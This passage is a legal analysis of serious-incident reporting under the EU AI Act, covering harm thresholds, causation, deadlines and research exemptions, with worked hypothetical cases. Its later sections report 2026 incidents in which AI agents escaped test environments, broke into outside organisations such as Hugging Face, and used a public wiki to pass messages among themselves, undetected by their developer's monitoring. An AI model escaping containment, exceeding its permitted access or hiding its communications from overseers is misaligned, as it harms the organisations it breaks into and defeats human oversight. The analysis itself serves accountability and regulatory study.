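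The standards bodies have tried to work faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if the comment stage goes well. Comments from that stage are then held for the next version, so the first edition of a standard may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. In its slides for the Council of the EU, the Commission also promised to issue transitional guidelines well before December 2027.

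### Written records of errors that harmed nobody

The call-ranking company and the dispatch centre now have a detailed written account of how the software fails, and Article 73 did not require them to report any of it. The Act in effect already requires AI companies to record near misses involving high-risk systems, so anyone who wants them to share these events confidentially will not have to persuade them to start keeping records. Persuading them to write candid records will be harder when an authority can ask to see the files.

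The records will also contain a good deal of information about individual employees. Suppose the recruitment software from the earlier example comes under the full rules in 2028, and the engineer again releases a faulty update on a Friday without running the four-hour test. No customer uses it over the weekend, so the provider has no experience from use to review, and Article 72 may not cover the event. But Annex IV requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. This update would have no report, and the accountability framework would probably show whose job it was to produce one.

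The file would be much less likely to show that skipping the test is routine, which is what the company most needs to know to prevent the next bad update. Article 20 requires an investigation into causes only when the system presents a risk. Otherwise, the company depends on her to volunteer the explanation, and the 13 elements in Article 17 don't include a channel for employees to report their own mistakes.

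## When must a failure of a high-risk system be reported?

Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems have to report "serious incidents". Article 3(49) treats an AI system's incident or malfunction as serious if it leads to one of four harms, even indirectly:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
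- serious harm to property or the environment

The July 2026 amendment changed neither article. The definition causes most of the difficulty because it doesn't specify how bad harm must be to count as "serious" or how closely the system must be connected to the harm.

### The guidance is still a draft

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025), a law firm's summary, gave 2 August 2026 as the date the final version was expected to take effect. Later in November 2025, the Commission's proposal for the amendment still listed the guidance among documents in preparation.

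As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a final version, so nobody can say yet what it will change. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, updated after the July 2026 amendment, still lists the text as a draft. The bank also gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for the reporting duty, which agrees with the Commission's view that Article 73 is not yet binding.

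The draft is unfinished, and several of its lists end in empty brackets where more examples should go. It also lists machinery among the products that Article 73 covers, which is no longer correct since the amendment. The guidance won't bind courts even when it is final, but national authorities will probably follow it, and companies that want reporting procedures ready for December 2027 have little else to work from.

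### How serious the harm has to be

The European Commission modelled its list of serious harms to health on guidance for medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness, even temporary impairment of a body function, and any condition that puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay. A psychological disease counts if it impairs significant life activities.

The draft sets a fairly low threshold for serious harm. In the example of the software that ranks emergency calls, two patients waited too long for an ambulance in April 2028 but recovered. If the delay had kept either of them in hospital for one extra night, that would have counted as serious harm.

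The threshold for critical infrastructure is much higher because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, the loss of records that nobody can reliably restore, and the disabling of a power substation that takes years to replace. A citywide blackout caused by faulty software would probably not count if engineers restored power the next morning, although a death during it could. If the provider can't tell within two days whether the damage is permanent, the Commission still wants an initial report.

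The Commission's draft treats harm to property as serious if the object can no longer serve its purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". Suppose the AI safety component of a €200,000 lift fails and damages the lift. Damage below €10,000 would never be serious harm to property, but an €8,000 repair could leave a wheelchair user stuck on the fifth floor for a month. The Commission also wants providers to consider the effect on people's quality of life, and the draft doesn't explain how to reconcile that with a fixed minimum.

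The Commission takes its criteria for environmental harm from the EU's directive on environmental crime: the area's condition before the damage, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible.

### Whether the system caused the harm

The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning". The European Commission describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. AFME (2025), a trade association for Europe's financial markets, told the Commission that it did not agree with these examples. The list is broad, since every online service has some downtime, but a provider only has to report these events if they lead to one of the four harms.

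It is harder to decide whether harm from expected errors must be reported. The call-ranking company decided before release that its software may rank up to 2.5% of calls too low. If a patient dies after one of these calls while the error rate is 2%, the software has performed as documented but has still misclassified the call. The death should be reportable, because the Commission lists misclassifications and neither its list nor Article 3(49) makes an exception for expected ones. With such an exception, a provider could reduce its reporting duty by setting a higher acceptable error rate.

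The Commission uses a but-for test to decide whether an incident caused a harm. The incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The phrase "in its concrete form" broadens the test. The death of a patient who would have died within a month anyway seems to count if the software's error made it happen sooner.

The cause can also be indirect, so a human decision between the software and the harm doesn't remove the provider's duty to report. In one of the Commission's examples, software misreads a medical image and a physician then makes the wrong diagnosis. In another, recruitment software discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer looks only at the remaining applications.

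But the Commission would exclude incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", an exclusion that Article 3(49) does not contain. One reason for the exclusion is that some reports would teach the AI authority nothing about the software, such as a report that a call handler sent an ambulance to the wrong street. But many of the mistakes people make with AI systems are about the system itself, such as trusting a suggestion they should have questioned. EU law on medical devices defines incidents more carefully, including "use-error due to ergonomic features", which means mistakes that the device's design encourages.

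The provider makes the first decision about whether an error was unexpected, and it has an interest in the answer. The call-ranking company wrote in its risk file that busy handlers might accept every suggestion without thinking, so it can hardly call that unexpected. A competitor that never considered the problem could claim that it was unexpected. That claim should fail, because the Commission would still include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which depends on what a provider should have foreseen. Even so, the careful company has created written evidence against itself that its careless competitor has not.

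### Breaches of fundamental rights

Article 3(49) requires harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment to be "serious", but sets no such threshold for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Read literally, it makes any such breach reportable if an AI system leads to it. The European Commission proposes a much narrower reading, under which providers would report only breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". (The Charter is the EU's bill of rights.) The Commission's examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes residents of certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

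The Commission argues that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. This worry is reasonable, because if companies had to report every minor breach of data protection law involving an AI system, the important cases would be hard to find. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, likewise asked the Commission to keep the definition of a serious incident proportionate.

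The Act's wording goes against the Commission's reading, though. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident", so any event on its list is serious for the purposes of the Act. The OECD, whose framework the Commission says it wants to follow, requires a "serious" breach in its own definition of a serious AI incident. The Act's list is almost the same but does not include that word.

The requirement of a large scale is even harder to defend than the requirement of a significant breach. One death is a serious incident, so seriousness can't depend on the number of people affected. If face recognition software wrongly identified one man as a murder suspect and he spent a week in a cell, that would be a grave interference with his liberty, but under the draft nobody would have to report it as a breach of his rights. The Act also has a separate term, "widespread infringement", for breaches that affect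 people in several countries, and sets a shorter deadline for reporting them. It would have little need for that term if only large-scale breaches were reportable. A better reading would exclude trivial breaches but include severe ones that affect a single person.

In the recruitment example, if the engineer's faulty update denied forty applicants an interview because they had gaps in their employment, it may have been indirect sex discrimination, since women more often interrupt their careers to care for children. Under the Act's text, her company would have to report the failure if it breached EU equality law. Under the draft, the company could argue that it need not report the failure because forty people are not a large scale, and the applicants would probably never learn of it.

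The same question arises for the call-ranking software before anyone dies. In the company's May 2028 audit, the software ranked calls from second-language speakers too low far more often than other calls. The difference in error rates does not by itself establish a breach of equality law. But if a lawyer concludes that it was indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, the company may have to report a serious incident, even though every patient recovered.

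### The deadlines and whose awareness starts them

Article 73, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets these limits:

| What the incident led to | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Any of the four harms, unless a shorter limit applies | 15 days after awareness |
| The death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
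| A widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. A provider that can't finish its report in time may send an incomplete one first, and the article sets no deadline for completing it.

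A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms or is likely to harm the collective interests of people in several member states. The European Commission applies the two-day limit to such a breach only if it is also a serious incident, although the words "likely to harm" might suggest that providers have to report some breaches before any harm occurs. The Commission's reading seems right, because Article 73(3) sets a deadline for the reports required by Article 73(1), which covers only serious incidents.

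It is less clear whose awareness starts the reporting period. Under the Act, the period runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The Commission's draft mentions only the provider when it sets out the three deadlines, but uses "provider/deployer" when it discusses critical infrastructure.

If the deployer's awareness always counts, a provider can miss a deadline before it has heard of the incident. A hospital that waits eleven days to tell the provider about a death would put the provider in breach. That result is harsh, and the phrase "where applicable" allows a milder reading, in which the deadline runs from the deployer's awareness only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place, and otherwise from the provider's. This is probably the better reading, but it lets a provider that wants to delay reporting benefit from deployers who are slow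 to notify it. A cautious provider would count from the deployer's awareness and write a short notice period into its contracts.

The Commission's draft also limits the delay by giving deployers 24 hours to inform the provider of a serious incident. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the Commission considers it unreachable, and the provider's duties pass to the deployer. If a small software company closes for a long weekend, a hospital that uses its software could therefore have to investigate that software without ever having seen the code.

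Neither the Act nor the draft explains what it means to be aware. A provider is probably aware once it knows of the harm and has some reason to connect it with the system. Article 73(2) requires a report immediately after the provider establishes the link between the system and the harm, and "in any event" within 15 days of awareness. A provider might argue that it isn't aware of a serious *incident* until it knows that its system caused the harm, but the 15-day limit would then be pointless, since a report would already be due immediately.

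### Investigating without spoiling the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authority, and the European Commission expects it to answer the authority's messages within 24 hours.

The provider may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authority first. The Commission gives three kinds of example:

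- changes to the components involved in the incident, including software updates and new settings
- changes that make data unavailable, such as overwriting the training data or switching off monitoring tools
- changes that make it harder to reconstruct the sequence of events, such as edits to log files

This restriction can conflict with the duty to correct a dangerous system immediately. If an engineer discovers why the software misranks heart attacks, the company can fix it right away provided it informs the authority first, because Article 73 requires notice, not permission. A short incomplete report that describes the planned fix should be enough. A sensible company would also keep a working copy of the old version, with its logs and settings.

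The article's ban covers only an "investigation which involves altering" the system, whereas the Commission's draft would require notice of "any change" that could impair the evaluation. A routine update that overwrites the faulty component destroys the same evidence without being an investigation. The draft is more useful in such cases, although a company fined for such an update could reasonably point out that the Act doesn't mention it.

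### A death in June 2028

On Friday 9 June 2028, a man calls the dispatch centre because his wife has chest pain. He speaks the local language as a second language. The software leaves the words "chest pain" out of its transcript and suggests priority 3. The handler is busy and accepts the suggestion. The ambulance arrives after 55 minutes, and the woman dies that night. The company had decided after its May audit to replace the speech recognition, but it had not finished doing so.

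| Date | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12 June, 10:00 | A nurse reviews the weekend's deaths, listens to the call and suspects that the ranking was to blame | The centre is now aware of the incident |
| Tuesday 13 June, 09:00 | The centre informs the company, then the authority | Immediately, or within 24 hours under the draft |
| Thursday 15 June | The company finds the error in the transcript and sends an incomplete first report, which mentions the planned new speech recognition | As soon as it suspects a causal link |
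| Friday 16 June | The company installs the new speech recognition and keeps a copy of the old version | Allowed, because it has informed the authority |
| Thursday 22 June | The authority tells every dispatch centre with the old version to rank calls from second-language speakers by hand | Within seven days of the company's report |
| Friday 14 July | The company sends the complete report | No fixed deadline |

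The ten-day limit expires on 22 June if it runs from when the centre became aware, and on 23 June if it runs from when the company did. The dates are only a day apart because the centre acted quickly. But a company that plans around either date has misread the article, which requires a report as soon as there are grounds for suspicion. The company had those grounds when the centre called on 13 June, so an authority could criticise even the report of 15 June as two days late.

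By 13 June the centre has told the authority about the death, but the authority's seven days to choose its measures start only when the company reports it. In the example, the authority has to choose them three weeks before it receives the complete findings. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it takes action. If the company also reports the death as a possible case of discrimination, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

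The company could try to avoid all this by blaming the handler, who heard the caller mention chest pain and accepted priority 3 anyway, but its own risk file makes that difficult. The centre's duty to inform the authority is a further safeguard, because the centre has an interest in blaming the software and will probably do so. The authority may learn more from two conflicting accounts than from one, though neither organisation has much reason to be candid about its own part.

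Suppose the investigation then finds that no ambulance was free for 50 minutes. A correct ranking would have brought help only five minutes sooner, and a cardiologist concludes that the woman would almost certainly still have died when she did. Under the but-for test, this was not a serious incident after all. The company still had to report it, because the duty to report a death starts with suspicion. Providers will therefore sometimes have to report deaths that their systems did not cause, and Article 73 has no procedure for withdrawing a report.

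### When another law already requires a report

The example assumes that the software is not a medical device. Some software for assessing patients is a medical device, in which case Article 73(10) limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The company would handle the death under medical device law. If it also suspected discrimination against second-language speakers, it would report that separately under the AI Act to an authority the member state has chosen for this purpose.

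Article 73(9) has a similar rule for the sensitive uses in Annex III. If another EU law already places "equivalent" reporting obligations on the provider, it reports only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations under the AI Act. The Act doesn't define "equivalent". The European Commission treats three other laws as meeting the test:

- **The Critical Entities Resilience Directive.** Operators of essential services must notify authorities within 24 hours of incidents that significantly disrupt those services or could do so.
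- **The NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity.** Organisations in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.
- **The Digital Operational Resilience Act.** Banks, insurers and other financial firms must report major computer-related incidents.

The Commission gives examples of what would still be reportable under the AI Act. Software used to allocate power cuts during a shortage might systematically cut off poorer districts, or a bank's model might reject loan applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods because it uses postcodes.

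This part of the draft has a serious flaw. Article 73(9) depends on whether the *provider* is subject to the other law. In the electricity example, the power company is subject to it but is often only the deployer, and the firm that sold it the software may have no duty under either directive. The Commission nevertheless concludes that, for all AI systems used in critical infrastructure, the AI Act requires reports only on fundamental rights. Under that reading, the software firm would not have to report a failure that destroyed a substation.

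The conclusion also fits badly with the rest of the draft. A few pages earlier, the Commission explains when a provider should also treat a disruption that a power company reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act. If providers in this sector never had to report disruptions, that advice would have little use and the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure would lose most of its purpose.

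It is also doubtful that NIS2 is equivalent in scope. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. This definition fits cyberattacks and outages well, but it may not cover a bad decision made by software that stays online and keeps its data secure.

For other products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys, the European Commission accepts that a provider may have to report the same incident under two laws. Reports could also overlap with those required for personal data breaches and under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Companies understandably want less duplication, and BSA asked the Commission to align the reporting duties with existing EU rules. The Commission has said it will explain later how the duties fit together.

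### Failures that harm nobody

On the same Friday evening, a handler at the next desk takes an almost identical call. The software again fails to detect the words "chest pain" and suggests priority 3, but this handler notices the error and changes the priority to 1, and the patient survives. Article 73 requires a report of the first call but not the second, although the software made the same mistake in both.

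The European Commission states in its draft that the Act requires reporting of serious incidents but not of mere "incidents". Article 73 does not cover events that could have led to one of the four harms but did not, which the OECD calls "AI hazards".

Article 3(49) covers only an incident that "leads to" harm, but the wording of other EU laws suggests that lawmakers could have included near misses. NIS2 covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers those with the potential to disrupt essential services. A duty to report every near miss would have been unmanageable, since handlers in this one dispatch centre corrected 12 dangerous rankings in a month, but lawmakers could have included only those that nearly killed someone.

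Providers and deployers must still report some failures that cause no harm, because they have separate duties to warn an authority about a system that presents a risk. These duties depend on the danger the system presents rather than on any single event, so one corrected call would rarely trigger them. A dozen corrected calls with the same cause might, but only if the handlers wrote them down and somebody noticed the pattern.

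## When must an incident with a general-purpose model be reported?

Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents since August 2025, so unlike Article 73, it already has real cases. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI reported one of its incidents to the AI Office but filed no formal report on another. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

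### How long "without undue delay" is

A report under Article 55(1)(c) has to cover the incident and possible corrective measures. It is due "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a specific time limit. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, uses the same phrase for breaches of personal data but adds a target of 72 hours where feasible, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes.

The Code of Practice fills this gap for the companies that signed it. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The Code sets these deadlines for a first report, as summarised in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

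| What the model led to, or probably led to | Deadline after the provider learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
| The death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

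The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in Article 73. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches has no equivalent there, and it is legally awkward because such a breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The Code requires a report of a breach that leads to none of those harms, but the Act may not. A provider could argue that a voluntary code can't extend a definition in the Act. That argument is weaker for a company that signed the Code and relies on it to show that it complies with the Act. Many breaches also expose personal data, which may bring them under the Act's definition because it covers infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights.

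A provider that hasn't signed the Code has to comply in some other way, and its only deadline is "without undue delay". The AI Office would probably still compare how quickly the provider reported with the Code's time limits, since the Office has no other published measure.

After the first report, signatories must send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Suppose a provider learns on 1 June that its model was involved in a cyberattack, sends its first report on 6 June, the last permitted day, and resolves the incident on 20 July. It must send an update by 4 July and the final report by 18 September. Article 73 sets no deadline for completing a report, so on this point the Code is stricter than the rules for high-risk systems. Signatories may combine several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline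 for the earliest. They must keep the documentation for at least five years.

### The reporting template

The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. Under the Code, a first report gives the following, as far as the provider knows it:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved and the evidence of its involvement
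- what the provider has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

If the provider doesn't know something yet, it records that the information is missing. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed. It also describes patterns from the provider's monitoring that could be connected with the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". So the Code requires providers to tell the AI Office about some near misses, but only after a serious incident.

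The Commission also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make it easier for a company to report early, before it knows whether it was at fault. The AI Office can't treat the existence of a report as a confession, but the statement doesn't restrict how the report's contents can be used, and they may still show that a safeguard failed and that the company knew it was weak. Act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice and compares it with the GDPR, under which notifying a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty.

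The Commission expects providers to collect information before a serious incident occurs, because evidence of what led to it is often scattered and easily overwritten. A provider that follows this advice will have records of small failures, much like those kept from monitoring a high-risk system.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained an intrusion and had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own and said it had become aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement.

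*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* both report that OpenAI also notified the AI Office. If the Code's five-day limit applied, it started when OpenAI realised that its own models were involved, which must have been between 16 and 21 July. The deadline would then have fallen between 21 and 26 July. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August, which might make a late report from July hard to punish.

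It is less clear that OpenAI had a legal duty to report. HSF Kramer, writing two days after OpenAI's disclosure, thought this would depend on the consequences, which OpenAI and Hugging Face were still investigating. Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to some service credentials, and was checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. If no personal data was involved, the incident is hard to fit into any of the four harms in Article 3(49), although it easily fits the Code's five-day category.

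The victim of a cyberattack often has to notify authorities under data protection or cybersecurity law. Article 55 is unusual because it also puts a duty on the company whose model carried out the attack. That company may know why the model behaved as it did, which the victim can't find out from its own logs. In this case, though, the company learned of the attack from the victim.

### Two incidents from May

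OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble in May, when they used RubyGems, an online registry of software for the programming language Ruby. The registry's operator says it stopped accepting new users for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, 2026).

The public learned of OpenAI's role four months later, when independent security researchers published their findings on 11 September. By the next day, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had used the platform. It said they had used it to carry out harmless tasks and gather public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. On 18 September, Euractiv reported that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident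 report.

The other incident from the spring involved DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The agents used the site for two months to pass messages to one another. Again, outside researchers revealed the incident. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and described it as misalignment, meaning the models had acted in ways their developer did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters' finding that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

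Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. On 7 September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web, drawing on Reuters, describes this as a report about the wiki and adds that Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent it. But Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach and not the wiki incident.

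People probably understood Regnier differently. He was answering questions about the wiki, but the "incident report" he mentioned could have been the one on Hugging Face. Euractiv's version is slightly more convincing because it is later and its reporter had been asking the Commission specifically about missing reports. Even if OpenAI did report the wiki incident, a report sent in September about events in the spring would be prompt only if OpenAI had just found out about them.

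Regnier also said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the Commission's questions

Anthropic announced during the summer that a Claude model had reached the internet in a test and gained access to three outside organisations. Soares reports that Google made a similar announcement on 18 September about a Gemini model and three companies. In the wiki and RubyGems cases, by contrast, outsiders published the story and the developer then confirmed it.

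The AI Office first relied on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over voluntarily. It judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic also filed a formal incident report.

The Commission's questions became more specific over the autumn. Its first requests, in or before September, went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They asked how companies secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models in use. On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. By late November, it had asked both companies for more details, which Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises:

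- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- whether new models are becoming harder to monitor

The first question suggests that the AI Office did not think the reports it had received gave a complete count. The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, also raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews.

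### Does the duty cover models that nobody has released?

The Act has two exemptions for research. One, in Article 2(6), covers AI made solely for scientific research. It probably does not apply to a company that develops models to sell them, even if a particular model never leaves the laboratory.

Article 2(8) is a more serious obstacle because it excludes any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63) also leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before their release out of the definition of a general-purpose model. A company could therefore argue both that the Act does not cover the test and that the tested model is not legally a general-purpose model.

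In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes from Article 2(8) that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. The model was unreleased, the test was internal, and in Küsters' view Article 55(1)(c) applies only to models on the market. Companies run their most demanding tests before release, so he expects this gap to recur. He points out that aviation has independent investigators who cover test flights as well as certified operations. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, likewise told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity."

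Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. The fact that more than one model took part supports both claims. HSF Kramer notes that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, which implies that Sol was already available. Article 2(8) covers only testing before release, so it would not exempt a test of Sol. If Sol helped cause a serious incident, OpenAI had to report it, even though the incident started in an internal test.

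Küsters' argument treats the incident as the work of an unreleased model, so it doesn't address this point. But according to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's later technical report found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. If that model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker. The Act's text seems to make the duty depend on whether a released model happened to take part in the same test, which would be strange.

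Andrš warns companies that the Act may cover a model they keep in-house. One of the Act's recitals supports this. It exempts a company's own model only if the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might be essential to providing that product, and a model that reads another company's customer records might affect people's rights. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so this argument is stronger for a model in regular internal use than for one still in testing.

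The European Commission has described its position in two ways. In September, it told Soares that the duties of providers of advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Article 55 partly supports this because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, release and use. They can't do that for development risks if their duties begin at release. However, this reasoning fits a model that the company eventually sells better than a research model that it never sells.

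In October, an unnamed Commission official gave a narrower version in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission will not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping a laboratory. The Hugging Face breach would meet this test because it affected customers in the EU.

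However, Article 2(8) contains no exception for escapes. It has one for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a trial that somebody runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI planned the escape. Scannell also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an escaped agent into service.

A better argument for the Commission is that Article 2(8) exempts testing as an activity, and breaking into another company is not part of any test that OpenAI meant to run. On this reading, the exemption covers what researchers do inside the laboratory but not what happens to outsiders. This fits the exemption's purpose, which is to keep regulators from slowing down research. But it doesn't resolve the argument from Article 3(63), which excludes the unreleased model itself and not just the test.

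If the harm was serious enough, OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face breach, because it involved a released model. For an incident that involves only unreleased models, the Act's wording supports Küsters's reading, although the Commission's makes more sense as policy. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts do not yet agree on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model before its release. A court may eventually have to decide. OpenAI's notification doesn't settle the question, because a company may report as a precaution without accepting that it has to.

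### Unintended behaviour without demonstrated harm

The wiki case would be difficult even if the Act clearly covered unreleased models. Nobody died or fell ill, no infrastructure failed, and nobody has shown damage to property. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches may not apply either, because anyone can edit the site without breaking in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the Code sets no deadline for this kind of event.

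The RubyGems incident is harder to classify. The registry couldn't accept new users for four days, which is a real disruption, and if the agents did attack it, the Code's five-day limit would probably apply. If they only used it to reach public information, as OpenAI maintains, there may have been no serious incident. The facts are in dispute, and OpenAI, which has to decide whether to report, also holds most of the evidence. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, because the only incident it clearly reported was the most serious one. OpenAI might also have believed that the research exemption applied, or have learned of the incident too late for a report to seem useful.

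Both incidents look like near misses for the Hugging Face breach in July. Agents from the same company had acted outside their developer's intentions two months earlier. If the AI Office had known about this in June, it could have asked OpenAI how it was isolating its tests from the internet.

But a duty to report near misses would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed them in time. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the wiki incident, and "weeks" before September could easily mean August. A reporting duty that starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents, and may even discourage it from looking. Other duties in Article 55, on assessing risks and securing models, have to make up for this.

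The AI Office could still learn of the wiki and RubyGems incidents through OpenAI's final report on the Hugging Face breach. Under the Code, that report should describe them among the related patterns if they are reasonably connected with the breach. But it would come only after the harm that earlier reports of these near misses might have helped to prevent.

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it said it was past time for the industry to agree on standards for reporting such events, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. It published one on 16 September and disclosed further cases of misalignment at the same time, according to Euractiv. The framework is voluntary and internal, and is meant to speed up incident reporting.

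These disclosures are valuable because the Act does not clearly require a company to report misalignment that harms nobody. But they are weak evidence that companies will report such cases without pressure, because OpenAI made them within two weeks of outsiders exposing both of its May incidents. OpenAI can also change its framework at any time, and breaking the framework would not in itself breach the Act. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still found at the end of November that companies decide how, when and what to report.

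### Possible formal investigations

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

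The investigations may not settle when a company has to report. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could prove such a failure without showing that a report was late or missing, or even that a serious incident had occurred. It would still have to explain why the research exemption doesn't apply.

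Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares another approach, which is to check whether the companies are keeping the commitments they made in the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cybersecurity incidents. The AI Office could then examine the five-day deadline directly, although a company that missed it could still reply that the Act never required a report.

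## What may authorities do with a report once they have it?

An authority may use an incident report as evidence against the company that sent it. The AI Act restricts who else can read the report, but it doesn't stop the authority from basing a fine on it. If the company reported the problem itself and cooperated, the authority has to consider that but doesn't have to reduce the fine.

In the invented June 2028 case, a woman died after software misranked her husband's emergency call. The company's first report mentioned its plan to install new speech recognition. The authority needs to know about the plan because it affects how long other callers will be in danger. But it also suggests the company knew about the weakness before the woman died.

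### Who else receives the information

The authority in the country where the incident happened receives the report first and must then share some of what it knows. The rules are split between the AI Act and the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, the general law on product supervision (EUR-Lex, 2024, consolidated version).

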